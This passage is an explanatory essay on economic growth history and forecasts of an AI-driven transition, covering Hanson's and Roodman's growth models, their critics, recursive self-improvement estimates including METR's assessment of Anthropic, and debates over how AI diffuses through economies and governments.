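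Hanson called these two eras "very speculative", and in 2000 he had already written that brain growth was not directly comparable with the growth of world product. The eras also fail the three-part test, which requires a single quantity whose growth accelerates. The size of the universe, the size of brains and the output of farms are different quantities, and changing the measure along the way can make almost any history appear to accelerate.

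### Why would a new mode begin when it did?

Roodman's main theoretical objection is that Hanson's sum, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were present from the start. A term that doubles every 15 years and overtakes the rest in 1903 must have existed in the year 1, when it would have been worth far less than a trillionth of a cent.

Hanson had a more sensible interpretation, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people may be more likely to discover a new mode when the economy is larger, because more of them are trying things. Either way, the timing of the jumps depends on size, so his theory has a feedback loop too.

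In the December 2000 version of Hanson's paper, each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Roodman points out that if such jumps continued forever, they would still produce a finite-time singularity. If every mode lasts eight doublings, a mode in which output doubles every 900 years lasts 7,200 years, the next lasts 72 years, and the one after that lasts less than nine months. All the modes together, however many follow, take less than 7,273 years. The two models therefore differ more in how they describe the past than in what they imply if growth continues forever.

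### Roodman's curve with luck in it

The same data can look like a straight line or a series of steps, depending on how one graphs them. Roodman plots world product against the number of years before 2050, with both scales logarithmic, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. Hanson plots growth rates against the size of the economy and sees steps. In his 2020 paper, Roodman tries to replace such impressions with a statistical test.

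He added chance to the growth equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in output Y over a very short time dt. The familiar term with s represents society reinvesting part of what it produces. The term with δ, which is normally negative, represents decay, as when people forget a technique. The last term represents luck, where dW is a random nudge up or down and σ sets how strong the nudges are.

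Each nudge changes Y, and the new Y affects all later growth. A plague can therefore set an economy back, or an early invention put it ahead, for centuries. Kremer's statistical work on population had treated luck as an error added to each period's growth, without tracking how it affected later growth.

Roodman fitted the equation to 36 estimates of world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He calculated how likely each estimate was given the one before, and gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest. The best-fitting value of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If the model is right, the true value is probably between about 0.45 and 0.65, well above the zero that steady exponential growth requires.

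This result holds up under several changes to the data. When Roodman multiplied or divided the ancient figures by as much as 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. Using DeLong's series gave 0.52. Including every year since 1950, instead of one year in ten, lowered it to 0.43. These checks mostly move the old figures up or down together, so they are a weaker test of what happens if one ancient figure is too high and the next too low.

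Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the starting point in 10,000 BCE. Actual world product stayed close to the middle of these simulations, mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because he had chosen the model's parameters to fit the same history. The observations are also not independent, since an economy near the middle of the range in one century is likely to be near it in the next.

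The model's results also depend on the start date. When Roodman fitted it to a million years of data, it gave the human economy of a million years ago a 98% chance of never taking off. With a start date of 10,000 BCE, it made take-off almost certain. He prefers the later date, partly because the development of language some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago may have changed how technology spreads, which means his single smooth curve may begin after a sudden jump.

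Roodman does show that a take-off can look sudden without any new mode of growth. In another simulation, which has no randomness, technology, capital, population and skills all help one another grow. Population starts at 1 and the other three at 0.03117. Almost nothing changes for thousands of years, and then all four grow explosively around 1800. If the three start at 0.03107 instead, the economy stays poor forever. The equations are the same throughout both runs, so a long calm followed by rapid growth doesn't by itself prove that the rules changed.

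### Too high in 1820, too low since 1960

The Industrial Revolution is nevertheless a problem for Roodman's model. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with its prediction. If the model were right, an outcome that extreme would have about a one in ten chance of occurring (p ≈ 0.1).

One in ten hardly refutes the model, but the errors that follow are more serious. If the model were right, high and low surprises would be mixed at random. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in the range the model predicted for each date, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. World product has grown about ninefold since 1960, so with B at 0.55 the growth rate should have more than tripled, barring bad luck, but it fell.

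In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plainer account of the work for Coefficient Giving, Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure the current slowdown is different. That is a fair warning to forecasters, but growth that comes in jumps would also have long lulls between bursts.

Roodman asked whether the apparent episodes in economic history were only noise around a smooth acceleration, and concluded that, within the structure of his model, they were not. In his comments on Garfinkel's essay, he wrote that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

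### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel disputed the claim that growth had been speeding up since the beginning of farming. He thought a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well. If the smooth curve is wrong, he thought it most likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed, rather than following Hanson's neat modes.

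His first objection was that the early figures rest partly on assumptions. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in DeLong's series that growth rates increase roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But DeLong worked out ancient incomes from population growth, and scholars have often filled gaps in population records with their own assumptions about how populations grow. A regular pattern in such data may simply reflect those assumptions. Estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that this is because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

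Garfinkel also tested the population data up to 1700, leaving out the modern surge. His estimate of B, roughly −0.2 to 0.5, is compatible with steady growth or a mild acceleration, but not with Kremer's value of 1. He gave the result little weight because he did not trust the data.

The answer can depend on one number, the world population in the year 1, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, singled out in his reply. McEvedy and Jones put it at about 170 million, compared with 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500. The table shows what happens if their figure for the year 1 is too low by a third.

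| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Growth sped up after the year 1 if the lower figure is right, but slowed down if the higher one is. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman borrowed for that date, and Maddison already preferred higher figures for Asia.

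Archaeology provides evidence independent of the old population tables. Researchers radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and other remains, then use the number from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived there. Garfinkel collected several such studies, and many show a surge in population growth within a particular millennium, at different times in different regions. The researchers usually attribute these surges to the start of intensive farming. This pattern looks more like separate regional jumps than one worldwide acceleration.

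Christiano doubted that the method could support this conclusion. People who take up farming live differently and leave different things behind, so the number of remains may rise faster than the number of people. He had also simulated smooth growth with random shocks, and found that single runs often look like two separate eras joined together. Garfinkel accepted some of this. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for deciding between the two views. He also wasn't sure whether archaeologists had identified intensive farming independently of the surges or had given that name to whatever came just before one.

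### What the two sides conceded

Christiano himself argues that a model with three growth modes has more numbers to adjust, so any particular version of it should seem less likely before one looks at the data. He also counts history in doublings of world product instead of years, because he thinks accelerations happen at random, at intervals that depend on how fast the economy is already growing. World product doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about seven times again between 1500 and 2000. By that measure, the last 500 years contain as much evidence as the previous 11,500, and growth sped up during most of them.

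Garfinkel replied that the centuries after 1500 can't settle the question, because a single transition spread over several centuries would also look like rising growth. The period also began with an unusual event, the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas to the rest of the world, which helped feed a larger population. He thought economic historians had good reasons to see a change in kind. Before that change, most people farmed, muscles and plants supplied most of the energy, nothing travelled faster than an animal or the wind, and there was hardly any organised research.

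Christiano thought this long list of differences weakened the case for a jump. If many separate things affect growth and each changes at its own time, overall growth should change smoothly. Anyone defending a jump therefore has to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that historians think they did change within the same few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country with cheap coal. Christiano replied that if trade had already sped up growth before the machines arrived, then that was the acceleration he wanted to explain.

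That exchange supports Christiano's view of the years just before industrialisation, but it doesn't change Garfinkel's conclusion about the farming era. Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to support an acceleration, and provisionally accepted that nobody knows whether growth had been rising much before the Industrial Revolution. He also saw a good reason for a jump at the start of farming, which amounts to Hanson's sum with two terms. If people live on food they find and food they farm, and only the farmed supply grows quickly, total growth will rise sharply when farmed food becomes the larger share.

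Garfinkel conceded Roodman's point that the important question is whether B is greater than zero, not whether it equals one. He also conceded that his own essay had switched between the two questions in a way that might mislead readers.

Roodman also complained that the essay never specified what random errors it allowed. Any curve, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if every mismatch can be called an error. Garfinkel accepted this too and proposed as a standard that, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. His own rough test is borderline by that standard, because the upper end of its range for B is about 0.5.

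In return, Roodman said his favourite part of the essay was the radiocarbon evidence for distinct regional accelerations. He also put significant weight on the possibility that all such episodes are over. He still thought the theory of jumps was incomplete, because he knew of no simple equation that produces jumps from the state of the economy. Garfinkel in the end claimed only that a one-off transition was at least about as plausible as a noisy acceleration.

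### Can better records settle it?

Separate regions could provide independent tests, but Roodman found the regional data too poor. Eurasia accounts for most of the world total, so studying it alone changes little, and the figures for the Americas before 1492 are too few and too uncertain for a useful test.

Data from single countries with good archives are more promising. In 2025 the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson published new estimates of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, based on wages and population. They allowed for the way plagues raised wages by making workers scarce. They found no productivity growth before about 1600, slow growth for the next two centuries, and faster growth from about 1810.

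English productivity did not grow for three and a half centuries, and then growth had a fairly definite start. This pattern fits a jump better than a long, smooth acceleration. But the evidence comes from one country, and growth began about two hundred years before steam power mattered much to the economy. England also took many of its techniques from abroad, so progress could have been speeding up elsewhere while English productivity stood still.

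## What does the past suggest about when an AI transition would come?

Hanson and Roodman see different patterns in past growth, and each extends his pattern to a date. Hanson's date is for another lasting jump in the growth rate, while Roodman's is for a finite-time singularity, the point at which a growth equation reaches infinity. Neither calculation uses any information about AI, which comes in only afterwards as the likeliest cause of the predicted change. It is more informative to ask what made growth accelerate before and whether AI could have the same effect.

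### Counting doublings

In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry. If each era lasts for about the same number of doublings, he wrote, the next jump seems "already overdue". If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the jump should come by about 2075. He assumed that growth would then speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, as it had before, so the economy would double every week to every month.

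These figures don't follow from the 15-year doubling time he gives for industry. Six more doublings at that rate would last from 2008 until about 2098. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in the flexible formula he published in 2000, which the same divisions turn into nine days to five and a half weeks. The world economy has grown more slowly than either doubling time implies. If it keeps doubling every 19 years, as it did after 2000, the six doublings will last until about 2122.

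The count of ten is doubtful too. Hanson used DeLong's data, in which the allowance for better and more varied goods adds two doublings. Roodman's series leaves out that allowance, and in it world product doubled fewer than seven times between 1820 and 2019. On that count, industry is not overdue. It reaches its seventh doubling around 2026 and its ninth in the 2060s.

Even with perfect counts, two or three eras are too few to predict closely how long the next one will last. Suppose, generously, that the lengths are random draws from one bell curve. Using only the eras of nine and seven doublings, the usual formula gives a 90% range of zero to about 19 doublings. Adding the brain era raises the upper end to about 27, because its 16 doublings are so far from the other two lengths. At 15 years per doubling, an industrial era of 27 doublings would end around 2260.

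Hanson's later blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* uses the same reasoning but dates the next transition more cautiously, to "sometime in roughly the next century".

### Where 2047 comes from

Roodman's date takes less counting. On a growth curve with a positive scale effect (B), the time left before infinity depends only on B and the current growth rate g:

years left = 1 / (B · g)

Roodman's fitted model implies growth of about 7% a year for an economy as large as the world's was in 2020. In the model, the growth rate is s·y^B and the time until output becomes infinite is y^(−B)/(s·B), which equals 1/(B × growth rate). With B at 0.55, that leaves about 26 years, which points to 2046. The full calculation, which includes random variation in growth, gives a median year of 2047. Roodman also reports a probability of about 10^−69 that no explosion ever happens.

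That probability assumes the model is right. In the model, only bad luck can prevent an explosion, and it would have to wipe out nearly all of an economy as large as today's. The chance that the model is wrong is far higher than one in 10^69. The model has overestimated growth since 1960, and the infinite output it predicts would break the laws of physics.

Roodman therefore offers two looser readings. One is that the forecast has the direction right, and output may increase enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI. The other is that growth could destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources, and end in collapse. Both fit his broader conclusion that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He contrasts this with the usual forecast, in which population levels off, poorer countries finish catching up and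 world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He asks readers only to use each view to question the other, not to prefer his model.

### What happens if the curve starts from actual growth?

Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, trusts the 2047 date much less. One of his reasons is that the world economy was growing at only about half the rate the model implies. Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy and gives little weight to recent growth rates.

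| Growth rate assumed for 2020 | Years left with B at 0.55 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as the fitted model implies | 26 | 2046 |
| 3.5%, the world average over the previous 20 years | 52 | 2072 |
| 2%, typical of rich countries | 91 | 2111 |

Davidson made similar adjustments to the full model and asked when growth would reach 30% a year. The original model's median date was 2043. Starting from 3.5% growth moved it to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later. He didn't claim that the adjusted models were better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow, but he gave their dates more weight than the original date.

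The predicted date also moves later over time. In the 1960s, when world output was growing at about 5% a year, the same formula pointed to about the year 2000. Another version of the extrapolation also predicted a date that has already passed. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that in Roodman's data the growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. A third rise on the same pattern would have brought growth to 30% a year by the middle of the twentieth century.

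His main objection is that the curve describes an economy in which more output leads to more people, and that link broke in rich countries around 1880. A curve fitted mostly to the earlier period cannot be used to forecast when a new link will form. If AI created such a link, the curve might again be a rough guide to how growth would accelerate, but forecasters would first need another way to predict when AI would arrive.

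Davidson wrote his report to find out whether economics ruled out the forecasts of his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She put the probability of AI that could push world growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He concluded that economics does not rule this out. He judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain. He thought the same of stagnation, which could happen because growth in the number of researchers is slowing.

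The economists in the most recent survey he could find were much more sceptical. All thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and had not asked about extreme outcomes. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The survey shows what economists expect if the twentieth century is a good guide to future growth, which is the point in dispute.

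### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson argues that AI could replace people in the old feedback loop between population and ideas. If AI systems can do research, extra output can pay for more chips and electricity, which run more AI researchers. A rich society that would not have more children might still buy more computers. It would also get new researchers sooner, because raising and educating a person takes more than twenty years, while a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the hardware.

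This argument makes the past relevant without assuming that eras have a standard length. It also partly answers a warning that Hanson applied to the intelligence explosion. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* points out that thousands of factors affect growth, so there are millions of possible feedback loops, such as good tutorial videos that teach people to make better ones. Only about five loops have ever produced a large jump in growth, so being able to imagine a loop is no reason to expect a jump. Davidson can reply that he is not picking one loop out of millions, because on the standard economic account the loop he describes has already operated for thousands of years.

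That reply depends on the account of the farming era being right. If Garfinkel is correct that growth did not accelerate before the Industrial Revolution, the loop between people and ideas was too weak to show in the data, and there is less historical reason to expect much from its return. The theory might still be correct, but it would have to be justified without that historical evidence.

Hanson expects the next jump in growth to come from machines that can substitute for workers. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such a substitute would affect nearly the whole economy. He notes that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, whereas the supply of workers grows slowly. He thinks the whole economy might double every month or so if factories could also make substitutes for workers, even if the machines never became cleverer than people.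 That doubling time is probably too short. A factory's yearly output may be worth many times as much as its equipment, but most of that output is not more factories, and an advanced chip plant takes years to build.

### The condition for acceleration

Restoring the loop does not guarantee that growth accelerates, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines multiply. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out where the line falls in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines help to produce both goods and ideas:

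output = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^β · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is technology, K is capital (including computers), L is the number of workers and S the number of human researchers. The exponent β says how strongly the flow of ideas responds to extra machines, and φ how much existing knowledge helps people to find more. If the number of people stays fixed, growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity when

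[σ / (1 − α)] × [β / (1 − φ)] > 1

The first bracket is how much extra capital the economy eventually builds when technology improves by 1%. The second is how much technology eventually improves when capital grows by 1%. If their product is above one, an improvement in technology adds enough capital to produce a further, larger improvement in technology.

The table gives the smallest β that meets the condition when σ is 1. The middle column uses the moderate value of φ from the earlier example of Jones's model. The last column assumes that ideas become harder to find as quickly as Bloom, Jones and their colleagues estimated for the American economy, which makes 1 − φ about 3.

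| Capital's share in production (α) | β needed if 1 − φ is 0.5 | β needed if 1 − φ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third, roughly the historical share | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.05 | 0.3 |

A β above 1 is implausible, because doubling the number of automated laboratories should at most double the number of discoveries. With the steeper decline, machines would therefore have to do most of the work of producing goods as well as the research, so that the extra output could buy enough further machines. With the gentler decline, partial automation of research would be enough. The answer depends on a number that economists know only roughly and that may differ from one field to another.

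### Four objections

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about growth of this kind in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The condition already includes one objection they considered, the difficulty of finding new ideas, but not three others.

The most persuasive argument concerns bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the tasks in a process instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the process would run only ten times as fast. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that whole economies are similar, with growth limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve. But a tenfold rise in output over twenty years would still mean growth of 12% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained. The limit also rises whenever AI takes over another task, reaching a hundredfold when AI does 99% of them.

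Governments could also stop or slow the process. Regulation and public opposition helped halt the growth of nuclear power in several rich countries. But restrictions on AI would have to hold in every large economy, and any country that relaxed them might grow much faster than the rest. This objection is more about when an acceleration would come than whether one is possible.

Physical limits could end an explosion in economic growth but would not prevent one from starting. The Earth's surface receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Output that grew by 30% a year would increase a thousandfold in 26 years, so an economy whose energy use grew in proportion would come near that limit within about a generation.

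Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly cause explosive growth, but that nobody has good grounds to be highly confident that it would. Davidson reached much the same conclusion using a different method.

### How strong was the loop in 2026?

The loop should appear first in AI research, because AI companies are the heaviest users of their own products. People call this recursive self-improvement, although they disagree about whether the term covers any help from AI or only full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the dispute by defining a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power.

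They start from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a given level of ability requires. By one measure, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it improved 700-fold in seven years. Greater efficiency leads to further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so that they can help to look for it. Progress sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than one:

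(direct effect) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. For example, if the direct effect were 0.4, capability responded by 0.5 and research responded to capability by 0.8, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. Because this is below 1, progress would fade unless people kept adding researchers and chips. Good's argument therefore has a gap, because a machine that could design a better machine would not start an intelligence explosion if each design was sufficiently harder than the last, or if the work had to wait for experiments, data or human judgement.

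Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. They estimated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, so a model ten points better would have to make research four times as productive. Based on what engineers reported about their own work, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, which would make research about 2.4 times as productive over the same ten points. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the return has been rising.

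A loop at 60% of the critical strength still multiplies an initial gain by 2.5, because a gain of 1 leads to a further 0.6, then 0.36, and so on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each improvement has a smaller effect in the next cycle of development if the number is below one, and a larger effect if it is above one. Progress can therefore be rapid while the number is below one, and the number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration.

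Estimates of how much stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself differ widely. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated a factor of five to ten, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.7. Naam added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### The evidence from Anthropic

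The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though most of the evidence comes from the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report because its staff survey, with a small sample and coarse questions, provided little evidence about the level of risk.

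In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its tests no longer detected improvements. By September the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

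METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

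METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, progress without AI's extra help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI raised that pace by about 60%. METR's finding that the pace doubled is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI alone had not doubled it. But METR also thought that the August report understated the overall acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

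The figure of 1.9 has several weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the estimate was only 1.7 without unreleased models. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

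A doubled pace does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a loop at half the critical strength would also settle at double the pace and stay there. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no company disclosed a system that set its own research agenda. However, METR saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, although its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

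The loop could also become self-sustaining inside AI research without much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. Narrow abilities could improve quickly for a while and then stall. For example, if a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

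*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that two feedback effects can reinforce each other. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere, the model reached a singularity within six years. Those six years start when software research is fully automated, so the result doesn't give a calendar date.

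### Is there a reason to expect any particular date?

Past jumps can be used to estimate the chance of another by 2100, but the estimate depends on whether time is counted in years or in doublings of the economy. There have been two jumps in roughly 12,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1%. By Hanson's count, there have been two jumps in 26 doublings, and the economy is likely to double four or five more times by 2100, which implies a chance of about 30%. Counting in doublings makes more sense, because a larger economy tries more things each year. Still, the two estimates differ thirtyfold, which shows how little two cases can establish about timing. They are better evidence that a large jump can happen at all, since a forecaster who had seen only farming would have had no example of growth at modern rates.

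Thresholds may be easier to estimate than dates. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models robots that help to build more robots. The year when robots would outnumber people varies greatly with the model's assumptions. The threshold at which a robot population can grow by itself is much less sensitive to them, because robots only have to build new robots faster than existing ones wear out.

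Farrell and Shalizi give no date for an AI transition, and their view of history implies that none is needed. If AI is a further stage of a Long Industrial Revolution, it has no single date of arrival, just as electricity had none, and its effects will come as people reorganise their work around it. The growth record of the past seventy years supports their view. IEEE Spectrum reports that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology affected it much, although computers spread throughout the period. But computers helped researchers without replacing them, so the comparison assumes that AI will also remain a tool. A world economy that doubled much faster than every 19 years would be evidence against their view. By the middle of 2026, there was no sign of that in the output and productivity figures that the Stanford lab tracks.

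## What does the past suggest about how an AI transition would unfold?

Economic history is a poor guide to when an AI transition might happen, but a better guide to what living through one might be like. Industrialisation is the nearest precedent, and historians know a good deal about who gained from it, how long the gains took to reach them, and how people fought over the results. Here, "singularity" mainly means losing the ability to predict and control what happens.

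### How long inventions take to matter

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to everyday life into four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new kinds of firms, new habits and new laws. AI companies can speed up the first two steps, but the other two depend largely on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be profound, as electricity's were, but gradual. In a set of slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan puts the time needed at "decades".

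Earlier technologies fit this account well. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds that the steam age began only after 1830. Electricity also spread slowly. The economist Paul David calculated in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after Edison opened his first power station in New York. By 1920 they supplied about half. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

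Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it or for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then took roughly another year to reach 200 million. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Prospect reports that their other examples of slow adoption include self-driving cars and software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients.

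One of their figures supports the opposite conclusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. But according to the same guide, use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. A better product was enough, without new habits or laws. Air traffic control, which still runs partly on mid-twentieth-century technology, is a better example of a barrier that a software update won't remove.

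Critics question whether older technologies are a fair comparison. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason AI might differ. When engines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced brains as well.

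Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. A hospital that must satisfy regulators, insurers and courts will move at their pace even if its software improves every week. They think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, though they concede in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Their case is strong for hospitals and airports but weaker for AI research, where the company that builds the tool also decides how to use it, and where the evidence from Anthropic already shows faster progress.

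### Struggles over what gets measured

Farrell argues in a 2025 post for Programmable Mutter that new technologies also spread slowly because they require social change, and people struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He and Shalizi apply this argument to government in their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They are replying to a simple picture of bureaucracy, in which a leader gives an order and each layer of officials distorts it a little. If that were the whole problem, obedient AI agents would solve it by carrying out the order as the leader intended. Some people have acted on this belief. Soon after the 2024 American election, one of the two authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't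 matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of those jobs anyway.

Farrell and Shalizi object that officials do much more than pass on orders. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to balance the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians. A computer could work out the best use of a fixed supply of steel once somebody had decided how many tractors a tank was worth, but that political decision was the hard part. Officials at every level make smaller choices of this kind and adjust to one another. People can tell an AI system to weigh the goals, but those who disagree about the goals will also disagree about whether it weighed them well.

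China's central authorities can't observe everything that happens in the provinces, so they have judged provincial officials partly by statistics such as economic growth. Measurement became a contest in which officials learned to manipulate the statistics and their superiors looked for figures that were harder to fake. The distortion was large enough that in 2012 the provinces' reported output added up to about 11% more than the national figure.

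Farrell and Shalizi expect the game between the centre and the provinces to continue in a new form even if a language model read every provincial document, because the officials being assessed also control much of what the model reads. An official can tell subordinates to write internal reports that make the model's summary flattering. Nobody can say in advance whether the centre or the provinces would gain.

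Surveillance has a similar limit. A government that wants AI to predict unrest needs examples of unrest to train it on, but repression stops people from showing their discontent. The system may then be poor at spotting a new protest movement, even if it is good at recognising the last one.

AI could still make government work better. The American armed services use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense has a programme to agree on terms, and language models are good at translating between such vocabularies. They could also connect a file in a Nebraska field office with Florida statistics that nobody had thought to compare it with. But they may miss what is unusual. Officials ask for public comments on a new rule partly to hear about problems they had not imagined, and a model that sorts thousands of comments into common themes may drop the only one that describes such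 a problem.

Farrell and Shalizi offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. Their argument about conflicting goals should hold whatever the technology, because it concerns disagreements among people. Their doubts about how models handle rare cases depend more on how good the models become. Human clerks miss unusual cases too, and the paper gives no measurements comparing the two.

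An automated summary has already harmed people in Australia. From 2015, the government checked welfare payments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Their yearly income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the system treated them as having earned that much while on benefits and calculated that they owed money back.

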